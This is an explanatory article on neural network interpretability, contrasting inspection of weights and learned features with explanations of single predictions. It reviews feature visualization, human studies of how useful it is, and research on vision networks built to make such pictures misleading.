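# Inspecting a neural network's weights and features, and explaining its individual predictions

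## What is the difference between looking inside a network and explaining one of its predictions?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "boat", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose how to arrange the steps, but nobody writes down the rules the program follows. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers used in the steps until most of the outputs are correct. The engineers then have a working program and a very long list of numbers, but no explanation of what any of the numbers is for.

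Researchers try to understand a neural network in two ways. They can inspect it by studying its parts to find out what it has learned in general, or they can explain a prediction by describing what led to one output on one input. Engineers looking for faults tend to inspect the network, while people who must accept or contest a decision tend to ask for an explanation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces inspection back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that the units of a small network could come to encode recognisable properties of the things it had learned about. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had learned, and found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper layers detected more complicated patterns. Saliency maps, which explain a single prediction by marking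 the parts of the image that mattered to it, date from about the same time. The survey defines interpretability as understanding what models learn and why they behave as they do. This definition covers both inspection and explanation, and combining them causes a good deal of confusion.

### A network small enough to write down

The usual teaching example is a network that reads handwritten digits. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson on a mathematics education site, describes one for images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network consists of layers of units, or neurons, each of which holds a number called its activation. The first layer has 784 units, one per pixel, and their activations are the brightness of the pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Next come two middle layers of 16 units each and a last layer of ten, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose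 unit has the highest activation.

Every unit after the first layer computes its activation *a* from the activations of the layer before it:

$$a = \sigma(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n + b)$$

The numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are weights. Each one sets how strongly one unit pushes the next up, if the weight is positive, or down, if it is negative. The bias $b$ sets how large the weighted sum must be before the unit becomes active. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinear step. In this lesson it is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Newer networks more often use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

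A pattern of weights can act as a detector. Suppose a unit in the second layer has positive weights on a short row of pixels, negative weights on the pixels just above and below, and zero weights everywhere else. Its weighted sum is largest when the row is bright and the pixels above and below are dark, so the unit responds to a short horizontal edge. Without the negative weights, it would respond just as strongly to a big bright blob.

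This network has 13,002 weights and biases, and training sets all of them. NumPy's tutorial *Deep learning on MNIST* describes the procedure for a similar network, using a public collection of labelled digit images. The weights start out random. The program feeds in an image, measures how far the output is from the correct label, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Then it moves on to the next image. The tutorial's network, trained on only 1,000 images, classified 58 per cent of its test images correctly after one pass through the training set and 77 per cent after sixteen.

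After training, a network's weights stay the same for every input. A new image changes only the activations, which are therefore specific to that image.

### Two kinds of feature

"Feature" has two meanings in this literature. An input feature is one element of what the network receives, such as a pixel, a word or a person's income. A learned feature is a pattern that the network has learned to detect. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at one angle, and a unit that responds to dog heads in any pose. A learned feature can be represented by a single unit or by a direction, which is a weighted combination of several units in a layer.

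Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more learned features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in tiny networks trained on artificial data, but researchers still dispute how much it explains in large ones. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but so would other arrangements. As the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a network could have no more features than neurons and still represent them along directions that each involve several neurons.

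### Where different authors draw the line

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish interpretation from explanation in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. An interpretation maps an abstract concept into a form that a human can make sense of. For example, a network may represent the concept "boat" as a unit in its last layer, which people can't look at directly. One interpretation of "boat" is an image that activates that unit as strongly as possible, which Montavon and colleagues call a prototype. An explanation is the collection of input features that contributed to the decision on a given example. It might be a heatmap, a copy of one photograph with colour on the pixels that supported the answer "boat".

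Both of these end in a picture, so it helps to see where they come apart. To find a prototype, a program searches over possible images $x$ for the one that gives the best value of

$$\log p(\omega_c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

where $p(\omega_c \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the class $\omega_c$ and the second term keeps the pixel values small. Now suppose someone cares about one photograph, $x_0$. Montavon and colleagues consider adding a penalty, $\eta \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$, for straying from it. A modest $\eta$ gives a prototype that resembles the photograph. As $\eta$ grows, the search converges on $x_0$ itself, and the result is the photograph that the person already had. At that point "what does a good boat look like to this network?" has stopped being a useful question, and a different one has to replace it: what is it about *this* image that makes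 the network call it a boat?

Montavon and colleagues' definitions don't require any knowledge of the network's internal workings. They say they want a functional understanding, one that characterises the model's behaviour from outside. They distinguish between a class in general and a single case.

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) draw a different distinction, between two ways of explaining a single prediction: introspection and justification. Their system names the species of a bird in a photograph and writes a sentence to explain the name. An introspective explanation describes how the model arrived at its output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification describes how the visual evidence fits the output, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". They chose to produce justifications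 because people who know nothing about computer vision may find them more useful.

Their training method shows that a justification can be only loosely connected to the decision. It rewarded the sentence-writing network for matching sentences that people had written about the bird, and for mentioning enough for another network to identify the species from the sentence alone. The second reward is why the system mentions the red eye, which distinguishes a western grebe from a Laysan albatross, when an ordinary caption might mention only a white neck and a black back. Neither reward depends on whether the classifier used the red eye. The sentence writer does receive image features and the predicted label from the classifier, but if the classifier had relied entirely on the water in the background, a sentence about the red eye would have earned the same reward.

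A follow-up by several of the same researchers found a gap of this kind. In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) built a system that answers questions about photographs and then justifies its answers. For each stage, it produces a map of the image regions it gave weight to. When asked what a person was doing, it correctly answered "skiing". The map from the answering stage highlighted the skis and legs, while the map from the justifying stage highlighted other evidence mentioned in the sentence. Researchers later disagreed about whether such maps are enough to explain a decision, so the answering map may not fully explain why the system answered "skiing". But the difference between the maps shows that a system can give weight to different evidence when answering a question and when justifying its answer.

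Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, puts the point most briefly, with a definition from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). A justification explains why a decision is good, and it need not aim to describe how the system actually reached it. A bank could justify refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's debts even if its network had gone by the postcode. Miller also sees why someone might prefer things that way. If the purpose of an explanation is to win trust, a convincing account can serve that purpose better than a true one, and then the person explaining and the person listening want different things. The worry predates neural networks. Early expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, explained themselves by printing the rules, and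 when that proved inadequate their builders turned to arguments for the decision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of that history, warns that relying too heavily on such arguments can put persuasion ahead of knowledge. (Usage varies, and some authors treat "justification" as a plain synonym for "explanation".)

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, sort whole systems by what the user gets. An opaque system gives an output without showing how it was produced. An interpretable system lets the user study and understand the mathematics that leads from input to output, as with a simple regression whose weights anyone can compare. A comprehensible system gives symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, that the user can use to work out how the input and output are connected. Doran and colleagues compare it to a doctor who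 tells a patient about a few important test results without explaining how the tests work, but who can explain the technical reasoning to other doctors.

A comprehensible system can still be opaque, since the symbols it produces may give no access to its mechanism. Doran and colleagues count pictures of what the units in an image network respond to as an aid to comprehension, not as interpretability, even though the pictures come from inside the network. The viewer still has to supply the reasoning that connects a picture to an output, which the researchers would eventually have an automated reasoning engine do.

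### Two questions and four kinds of account

Montavon and colleagues ask whether an account concerns the model in general or one case, while Hendricks and colleagues, and Miller, ask whether it reports the computation or only supports the output. These are separate questions, but everyday definitions often combine them. For example, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the ability to give an after-the-fact reason for a specific output. The definitions differ both in what is described (mechanics or a reason) and in scope (the model or a single output), so neither term covers an account of the mechanics behind a single output.

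Keeping the questions apart gives four boxes:

| | Reports the computation | Only supports the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole model** | Filter picture | General definition of a class |
| **One case** | Heatmap; traced computation | Written reason |

A filter picture is a drawing of the weights that lead into a unit. In the digit network, each unit in the second layer has 784 incoming weights, which fit into a 28-by-28 grid. The grid is the same whatever image comes in. It shows part of the computation exactly, but it can still be hard to interpret. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* shows these grids for a trained network that classified about 96 per cent of new images correctly. They look almost random, with none of the clean, small edges hoped for in the earlier lesson.

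Tracing a computation means following the activations on one input. In a simple version from the same lesson, you draw a 3, slowly extend it into an 8, and watch which second-layer units change as the prediction flips. The weights affect these activations too, but the result applies only to that drawing.

A heatmap belongs in the same box as the trace because it is also meant to show what mattered in one case. It is much coarser, since it gives each pixel a score but leaves out everything that happened between the pixels and the answer. It belongs in this box only if the scores follow what the network computed. A heatmap that only highlights the parts of a boat that a person would point to belongs one box to the right.

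The written reason is the western grebe sentence. Hendricks and colleagues also supply an example for the remaining box. As a baseline, they trained a model that received only the species label, not the photograph, so it produced the same sentence for every picture of a western grebe. Such a sentence may describe the species accurately, but it doesn't describe the classifier.

The table's categories are less distinct than they look. An account is faithful if it matches the computation the network carried out, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues for treating this as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible for any method to meet. Some cases also fall between the rows. Montavon and colleagues mention biomedical data, where it often makes more sense to study patients at a certain stage of a disease than the whole model or a single patient.

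The wording of an account doesn't show whether it explains a network's prediction. "Filter 2 has a high activation" describes the network's internals, but it could be false, or true and irrelevant to the label. "It has red eyes" describes the bird, but it could be exactly what the classifier used. Finding out requires checking the account against the network.

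## How are weights and learned features made visible, and can the pictures be trusted?

### Plotting the weights directly

The weight grids from the digit network looked almost random, even though the network worked well. The same kind of plot is much easier to read for AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. AlexNet is a convolutional network, so it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The sums from one filter form a channel, a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Most of the studies below treat each channel as one unit and average its activation over all positions.

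AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) explain that plotting these filters works because an 11-by-11 grid is large enough to hold a visible pattern, and each position has three weights, for red, green and blue, which a plot can combine into a single colour. Many of the resulting pictures clearly show stripes at one angle or blobs of colour. Zeiler and Fergus used plots like these to decide how to change the network's design.

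The method breaks down at the second layer. A filter in a hidden layer takes its input from the previous layer's channels, which don't correspond to colours. There may be a hundred or more channels, so the weights at one position no longer fit into one coloured square. The grids are also smaller, often 5 by 5. Because nonlinear steps come between the image and a hidden layer, a positive weight there doesn't mean that the unit prefers bright pixels. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that plots of hidden weights can mislead for this reason, and say this is why AlexNet's creators showed only the first layer.

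Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare a network's weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which are complete but refer to storage locations whose contents nobody has labelled. A quick way to visualize a hidden layer's weights is to compress its many input channels into three and show those as red, green and blue. Voss and colleagues did this for InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) and found smooth spatial patterns, which are a useful sign that the units have learned something. In one of the last layers, the patterns were all horizontal bands. A plot like this shows that the weights are regular, but not what they are for.

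### Adding pictures of the units

To understand what a hidden weight does, one has to know what the two units it connects respond to. Voss and colleagues choose a unit to study and find the input channels with the largest weights leading to it. The weights from each channel form a small two-dimensional grid of positive and negative values. Next to each grid, they put a picture of what the input unit responds to and another for the output unit. They compare these pictures to the variable names that someone reverse-engineering a program would add as they worked out what each storage location held.

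Visualizing weights can turn a block of numbers into something like a rule. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cars. Voss and colleagues pictured its incoming weights at each position and found that they favour window features in the upper positions and wheel features in the lower ones, so the unit responds roughly to windows above wheels.

The important connection is often between units several layers apart. Voss and colleagues then multiply the weights of the layers together, ignoring the nonlinear steps or replacing them with linear ones. For example, one unit gets its strongest input from a group of units that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. Multiplying back one more layer shows that, together, these inputs make the unit detect an absence of colour in the centre of its area.

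The multiplied weights can also be badly wrong. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors, which respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. A unit that detects fine texture excites such a detector in some images and inhibits it in others. These effects cancel in the product of the weights, so the fine-texture unit appears to have almost no influence when it has a strong one. The network keeps the two cases separate through nonlinear steps, which the multiplication leaves out.

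Each unit has a few large weights and a long tail of small ones that nobody looks at. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights matter, but suspect they could be important because of polysemantic units. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also describes polysemantic units as an obstacle. Weights are attractive because they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context, but a polysemantic unit contributes to different features in different contexts. If a unit responds to cat faces as well as cars, labelling it "car" makes its weights look clearer than they are.

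Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the pictures used as labels can themselves be hard to interpret. When they are, the method has only moved the problem from the weights to the pictures. So how people make these pictures, and how good they are, matters a great deal.

### Creating an image that activates a unit

In training, a program keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation, the method behind the prototype boat, does the reverse: it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. The program usually starts with random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If $s(x)$ is the activation of the unit on image $x$, each step is

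$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the search may end at a local maximum, so there is no guarantee of finding the best possible image.

The target can be nearly anything inside the network, such as one unit, a class in the last layer or a direction across many units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, visualises a group of neurons by maximising the sum of their activations.

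On its own, however, this procedure produces noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that the typical result is an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit very strongly. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Part of the cause seems to be that networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, which introduces fine patterns into the calculated pixel changes, but Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands the effect.

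The remedy is a regulariser, a penalty $R(x)$ for looking unnatural. The search for the boat used $\lVert x \rVert^2$; in general, the program looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, s(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Many regularisers are simple. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert moved the image by up to 16 pixels and turned it by up to 5 degrees. They also ran the search on the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which reduces the fine patterns. MACO, a newer method that several of the studies below use for comparison, keeps the strength of each frequency at the level of a typical photograph and changes only how the frequencies line up.

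More ambitious methods use a second model that has learned what real images look like. Montavon and colleagues call this model an expert. If it gives each image a probability $p(x)$, the search becomes

$$\max_x \; \log p(\omega_c \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

By Bayes' rule, the sum equals $\log p(x \mid \omega_c)$ plus a constant, so the result should be the most probable image of the class $\omega_c$. This holds only if both models are accurate, which we can't assume of the classifier because it is the model being examined.

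If the expert is too weak, the search can end far from any real image, and the result doesn't represent the class. If it is too strong, the search mostly maximises $p(x)$, and the picture shows what the expert has learned. Suppose a classifier recognises boats only by the water around them. An expert that has learned that open water often has a boat on it could add a convincing boat to the picture and hide this fault. Montavon and colleagues therefore recommend a slightly weak expert, perhaps one that only favours natural colours, for people checking a model for faults. For people who already trust the classifier and want to learn about a class, a weak expert is the greater danger.

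Montavon and colleagues made pictures of handwritten digits using a simple penalty, an expert, and a generator, a model that produces images from short codes. The network classified every picture with full certainty, but only the expert and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits, so the network's confidence doesn't help in choosing among the methods.

A regulariser can also shape a picture in ways that are easy to mistake for findings. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies activation maximisation to biomedical images, with a penalty on pixel values that promotes dark backgrounds. The penalty may well be sensible, but viewers need to know that it causes the darkness, which doesn't reflect what the network has learned to detect.

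Even a clear picture may show only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give the example of a unit whose picture suggests the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They generated several pictures together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Real images supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. But the extra term can also add unrelated things, such as eyes, just to make the pictures differ.

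A polysemantic unit really does respond to a mixture of different things, so more varied pictures won't make it coherent. Many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features from a large dictionary. They then visualize these features instead of individual neurons, as the 2026 biomedical study does.

### Finding real images that activate a unit

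A much simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. This requires no regulariser, and the images always look natural. Images that activate the unit only moderately are also easy to find this way, whereas activation maximisation doesn't normally provide them.

The drawback is that things often appear together in photographs. If a unit's top images all show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the face, the eyes or the fur. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert see this as the main reason to generate images by optimisation, which they think separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to accompany it.

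Whole photographs can also be too coarse. Vision transformers cut an image into small patches before processing it, and features in their early layers often activate on only a few patches, sometimes just one. A gallery of whole images shows very little about these features, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) displays the patches that activate each feature most.

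The rule for selecting which images to show also matters. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the practice of keeping every image above some activation threshold. When strong activations are rare, most of the selected images will be only just above the threshold, so moving it slightly can change many of them. If a researcher instead keeps only the few images with the highest activations, those may not be typical of what activates the feature.

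### Testing whether the pictures help people

For years, researchers judged these pictures mainly by how convincing they looked. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested them experimentally in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which of two new photographs will activate the unit more.

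Ten people took part in the main experiment. In each trial they saw reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either synthetic images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the unit strongly. With synthetic images they were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the images did carry information. With ImageNet photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time, more confident, and on average 3.7 seconds faster.

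A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking by a larger margin, with 91 per cent for natural images and 72 for synthetic ones. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, as readers of papers often do, the figures dropped to 73 and 64 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants also did not do significantly better on units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked out as especially easy to interpret, so an unlucky choice of units is less likely to explain the result.

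This test was arguably unfair to synthetic images, which are supposed to be better at isolating the part of an image that matters. The new photographs were among the most extreme in the collection, so a participant could often match them to similar photographs without knowing which part mattered.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy, they covered the square that reduced the activation most, and in the other, the square that reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more, so they needed to know which part of the photograph the unit was responding to.

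Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, and the two lead researchers also took the test. They scored as follows:

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic and natural together | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images gave no advantage over natural ones. The low scores in every row are perhaps more troubling. People with no reference images got 60 per cent, apparently by using common sense about what matters in a photograph. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored 63 per cent, so the 67 per cent that people got with reference images is a small gain.

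The experiment is limited because a square of fixed size may cover more or less than the part that matters, and performance varied widely between units. The task was fairly easy with some units, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. Still, the supposed strength of synthetic images should have been most visible in this task. Other researchers have since adopted it, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses it to assess MACO on three networks.

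### Are newer networks easier to read?

Both experiments used InceptionV1, a network from the mid-2010s. A larger network might have enough units to give each feature its own, which would make the units easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters (weights and biases), to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

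They found no benefit from scale. With natural images, people scored about 80 per cent on most of the networks, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Natural images beat synthetic ones on all the networks for which they made both. (They made no synthetic images for vision transformers, because they didn't think there was a sound method for doing so.)

The score of 80 per cent depends on how extreme the photographs are. The original task used photographs from the very top and bottom of a unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the task a little harder by drawing the photographs from around the 99th percentile instead. Scores with natural images fell sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance, even though an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of images do.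 So people had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most, without learning much about how it responds to others.

One possible reply is that the study assumed features line up with individual units. If the networks store features along directions instead, the units could be confusing even though the features are clear. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge this assumption. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) adds that superposition affects some networks more than others, so comparing networks by their neurons can hide real differences between them. It also notes that the human studies covered only a small fraction of each network's units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that having people test all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A later automated method, discussed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*,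 replaced people's judgements with a measure of how similar images look. By this measure, the differences between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

The objection weakens the comparison between networks, but it does much less to defend the pictures. People generally make a picture of a neuron to learn what it does, and the experiments measured whether people learned this from the pictures.

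### Networks whose pictures show something else

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a clear, convincing picture can be completely wrong. They built networks in which the pictures have nothing to do with how the units behave on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues' first method adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose one unit in the network responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. The method adds a new output unit connected to both, and a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. When the input is a photograph, the classifier's signal pushes the doughnut route below zero, where ReLU turns it off, and the new unit copies the feather unit. When the input is synthetic, the classifier turns off the feather route instead, and the new unit copies the doughnut unit. Activation maximisation starts from noise and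 never passes through anything resembling a photograph, so it stays on the doughnut route and produces a picture of a doughnut, even though the new unit responds only to feathers in real photographs.

They did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could also swap pictures between units, or make the pictures show the Mona Lisa by wiring in a fixed pattern.

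A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units with a bias so negative that no photograph could activate them. These units do nothing in normal use but determine the picture during visualisation. In ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, this made the pictures for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

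The trick works because the network processes synthetic images and photographs along different routes. This could also happen by accident in an ordinary network, even though one is unlikely to contain such circuits. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this separation in an unaltered InceptionV1. For each class, they compared the activations that generated pictures and photographs produced in every layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

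The similarity was around zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Zero means that a synthetic cat and a photograph of a cat produced activations no more alike than those of a cat and an aeroplane. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a picture of a cat can have unusual colours and textures. But the middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, and a picture that shows how the network recognises cats ought to activate the same part detectors as a cat does.

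Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence comes from one visualisation method applied to the output units of one network. A picture can still give a fair idea of what a unit responds to, as Borowski's participants found, even if it activates the unit through an unusual path in the network. But it is a poor guide to how natural images activate that unit.

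### What a maximum can prove

Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every method of activation maximisation, even a perfect one. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation would provide the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with their values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. They ask how well someone with this information could predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

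There is an easy answer that ignores the pictures entirely: always guess the midpoint. The error can never be more than half the range,

$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

They proved that, for neural networks in general, no rule for reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error than this. For any unit, there is another with exactly the same pictures and values on which the rule does no better than the midpoint. No rule can even guarantee a correct answer from the pictures about whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

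For example, a unit might compute $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ from two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, where both weights are positive and add up to 1. Its activation is always highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black. If only the first pixel is white, the activation is $w_1$, which could be 0.9 or 0.1. The all-white and all-black pictures are the same in either case, because they depend only on the sign of each weight, not its size.

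The exceptions are narrow. The pictures do determine a constant function or a linear function of a single input. They can also show whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum if the function changes slowly enough from image to image and the user knows how slowly.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it describes the worst case. It doesn't show that pictures usually mislead, and trained networks may be much better behaved than the functions in the proof. Luck alone doesn't explain the participants' score of 82 per cent. But the theorem is consistent with what Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found when they used less extreme photographs. The synthetic images showed people the peak of a unit's activation, which gave them almost no help with activations even slightly below the peak.

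### Better pictures and better checks

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion, and advise against relying on them to audit a network that someone else has trained. They also repeat the common advice to look at real images alongside the synthetic ones. This seems sensible, although in the occlusion experiment people shown both kinds of image scored no higher than people shown only one. Other researchers have shown that real images are open to tampering too, by manipulating which ones rank highest.

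Another response is to change the network. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small, malicious changes to its input, which should leave fewer of the noisy patterns that spoil activation maximisation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel included a ResNet-50 trained this way, and synthetic images of its units were substantially more helpful than those of the ordinary version, though natural images were still far more helpful. Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks with stronger constraints, such as greater linearity, so that the theorem's pessimistic cases can't arise.

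*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) improves the pictures by matching the activations of real images instead of maximising an activation. It records how the activations in several layers are distributed for a set of real images, such as photographs of a class, then searches for an image with a similar distribution. The search avoids images that repeat the same eye many times, because they would produce far too many high activations.

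ResNet-50, the network being visualised, assigned only 29 per cent of MACO's pictures to the intended class, even though MACO had optimised them for that class, compared with 99.9 per cent of VITAL's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the class in 13 per cent of MACO's pictures and 67 per cent of VITAL's, close to its 69 per cent for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also received much higher ratings, and participants' unaided descriptions of them were closer to the correct class.

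These are big improvements, but they come partly from the extra information VITAL uses. It copies statistics from real images of the class, so we should expect its pictures to resemble the class. If boats in the photographs are always on water, water will probably appear in the picture whether or not the network needs it. To address this problem for units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues weight the activations by how much each contributes to the unit, so that grass in the background of bird photographs doesn't appear in the picture of a beak detector. The picture then depends on the contribution scores, which come from a method with its own assumptions.

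Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a whole distribution of images. They start with the distribution of natural images, $p(x)$, and ask for the smallest change to it that raises the feature's average activation to a chosen level. The answer is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

When $\beta$ is zero, this gives ordinary images. As $\beta$ increases, images that activate the feature become more common, but there is no sharp threshold. Nobody knows $p(x)$ exactly, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and nudge each step towards higher activation.

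They tried this on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people and two AI models rated sets of images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they shared a meaning, without knowing which method had produced them. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92. However, the comparison included only methods that generate images, so it doesn't show whether the new pictures beat real photographs, as Borowski and colleagues had asked of any new method. The raters also judged clarity and didn't have to predict activations, so a generator that draws coherent scenes well could score highly while adding details that don't affect the feature. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method may be biased towards natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

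A way to find out that a picture is wrong may be more useful than a clearer picture. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the meaning of each learned feature as a hypothesis. The images that activate a feature suggest what it stands for. A researcher can test this by changing only that feature's activation inside the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If a feature supposedly stands for dog fur, but turning it down has no effect on how the network handles furry dogs, either the label is wrong or the network doesn't use the feature for that purpose.

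## Why do the weights not explain an individual prediction?

A network's weights alone don't explain why it classified a particular photograph as a car, even if every unit has been correctly labelled and every weight is easy to interpret. For a given input, a weight's effect is the weight multiplied by the activation of the unit it leads from, and that activation depends on the input.

### Two inputs, one set of weights

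A network with two hidden units is enough to show the difference. It receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - 2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2), \qquad y = 5h_1 + h_2$$

Both hidden units use ReLU. The first, $h_1$, has a bias of −2, so it outputs zero unless $x_1$ exceeds 2. The largest weight, 5, connects $h_1$ to the output, so someone who read only the weights would probably conclude that the network relies mainly on $x_1$.

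| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Contribution of $h_1$ | Contribution of $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 1) | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

On the input (1, 3), the largest weight contributes nothing, and the whole output comes from $x_2$. On (4, 1), the same weight contributes 10 of the total output of 11.

The weights are the same in both rows, so any explanation based on them alone must also be the same for both, no matter how you read them. But the first output came entirely from $x_2$ and the second came mostly from $x_1$, so a single explanation would either be wrong about one of them or too general to describe either.

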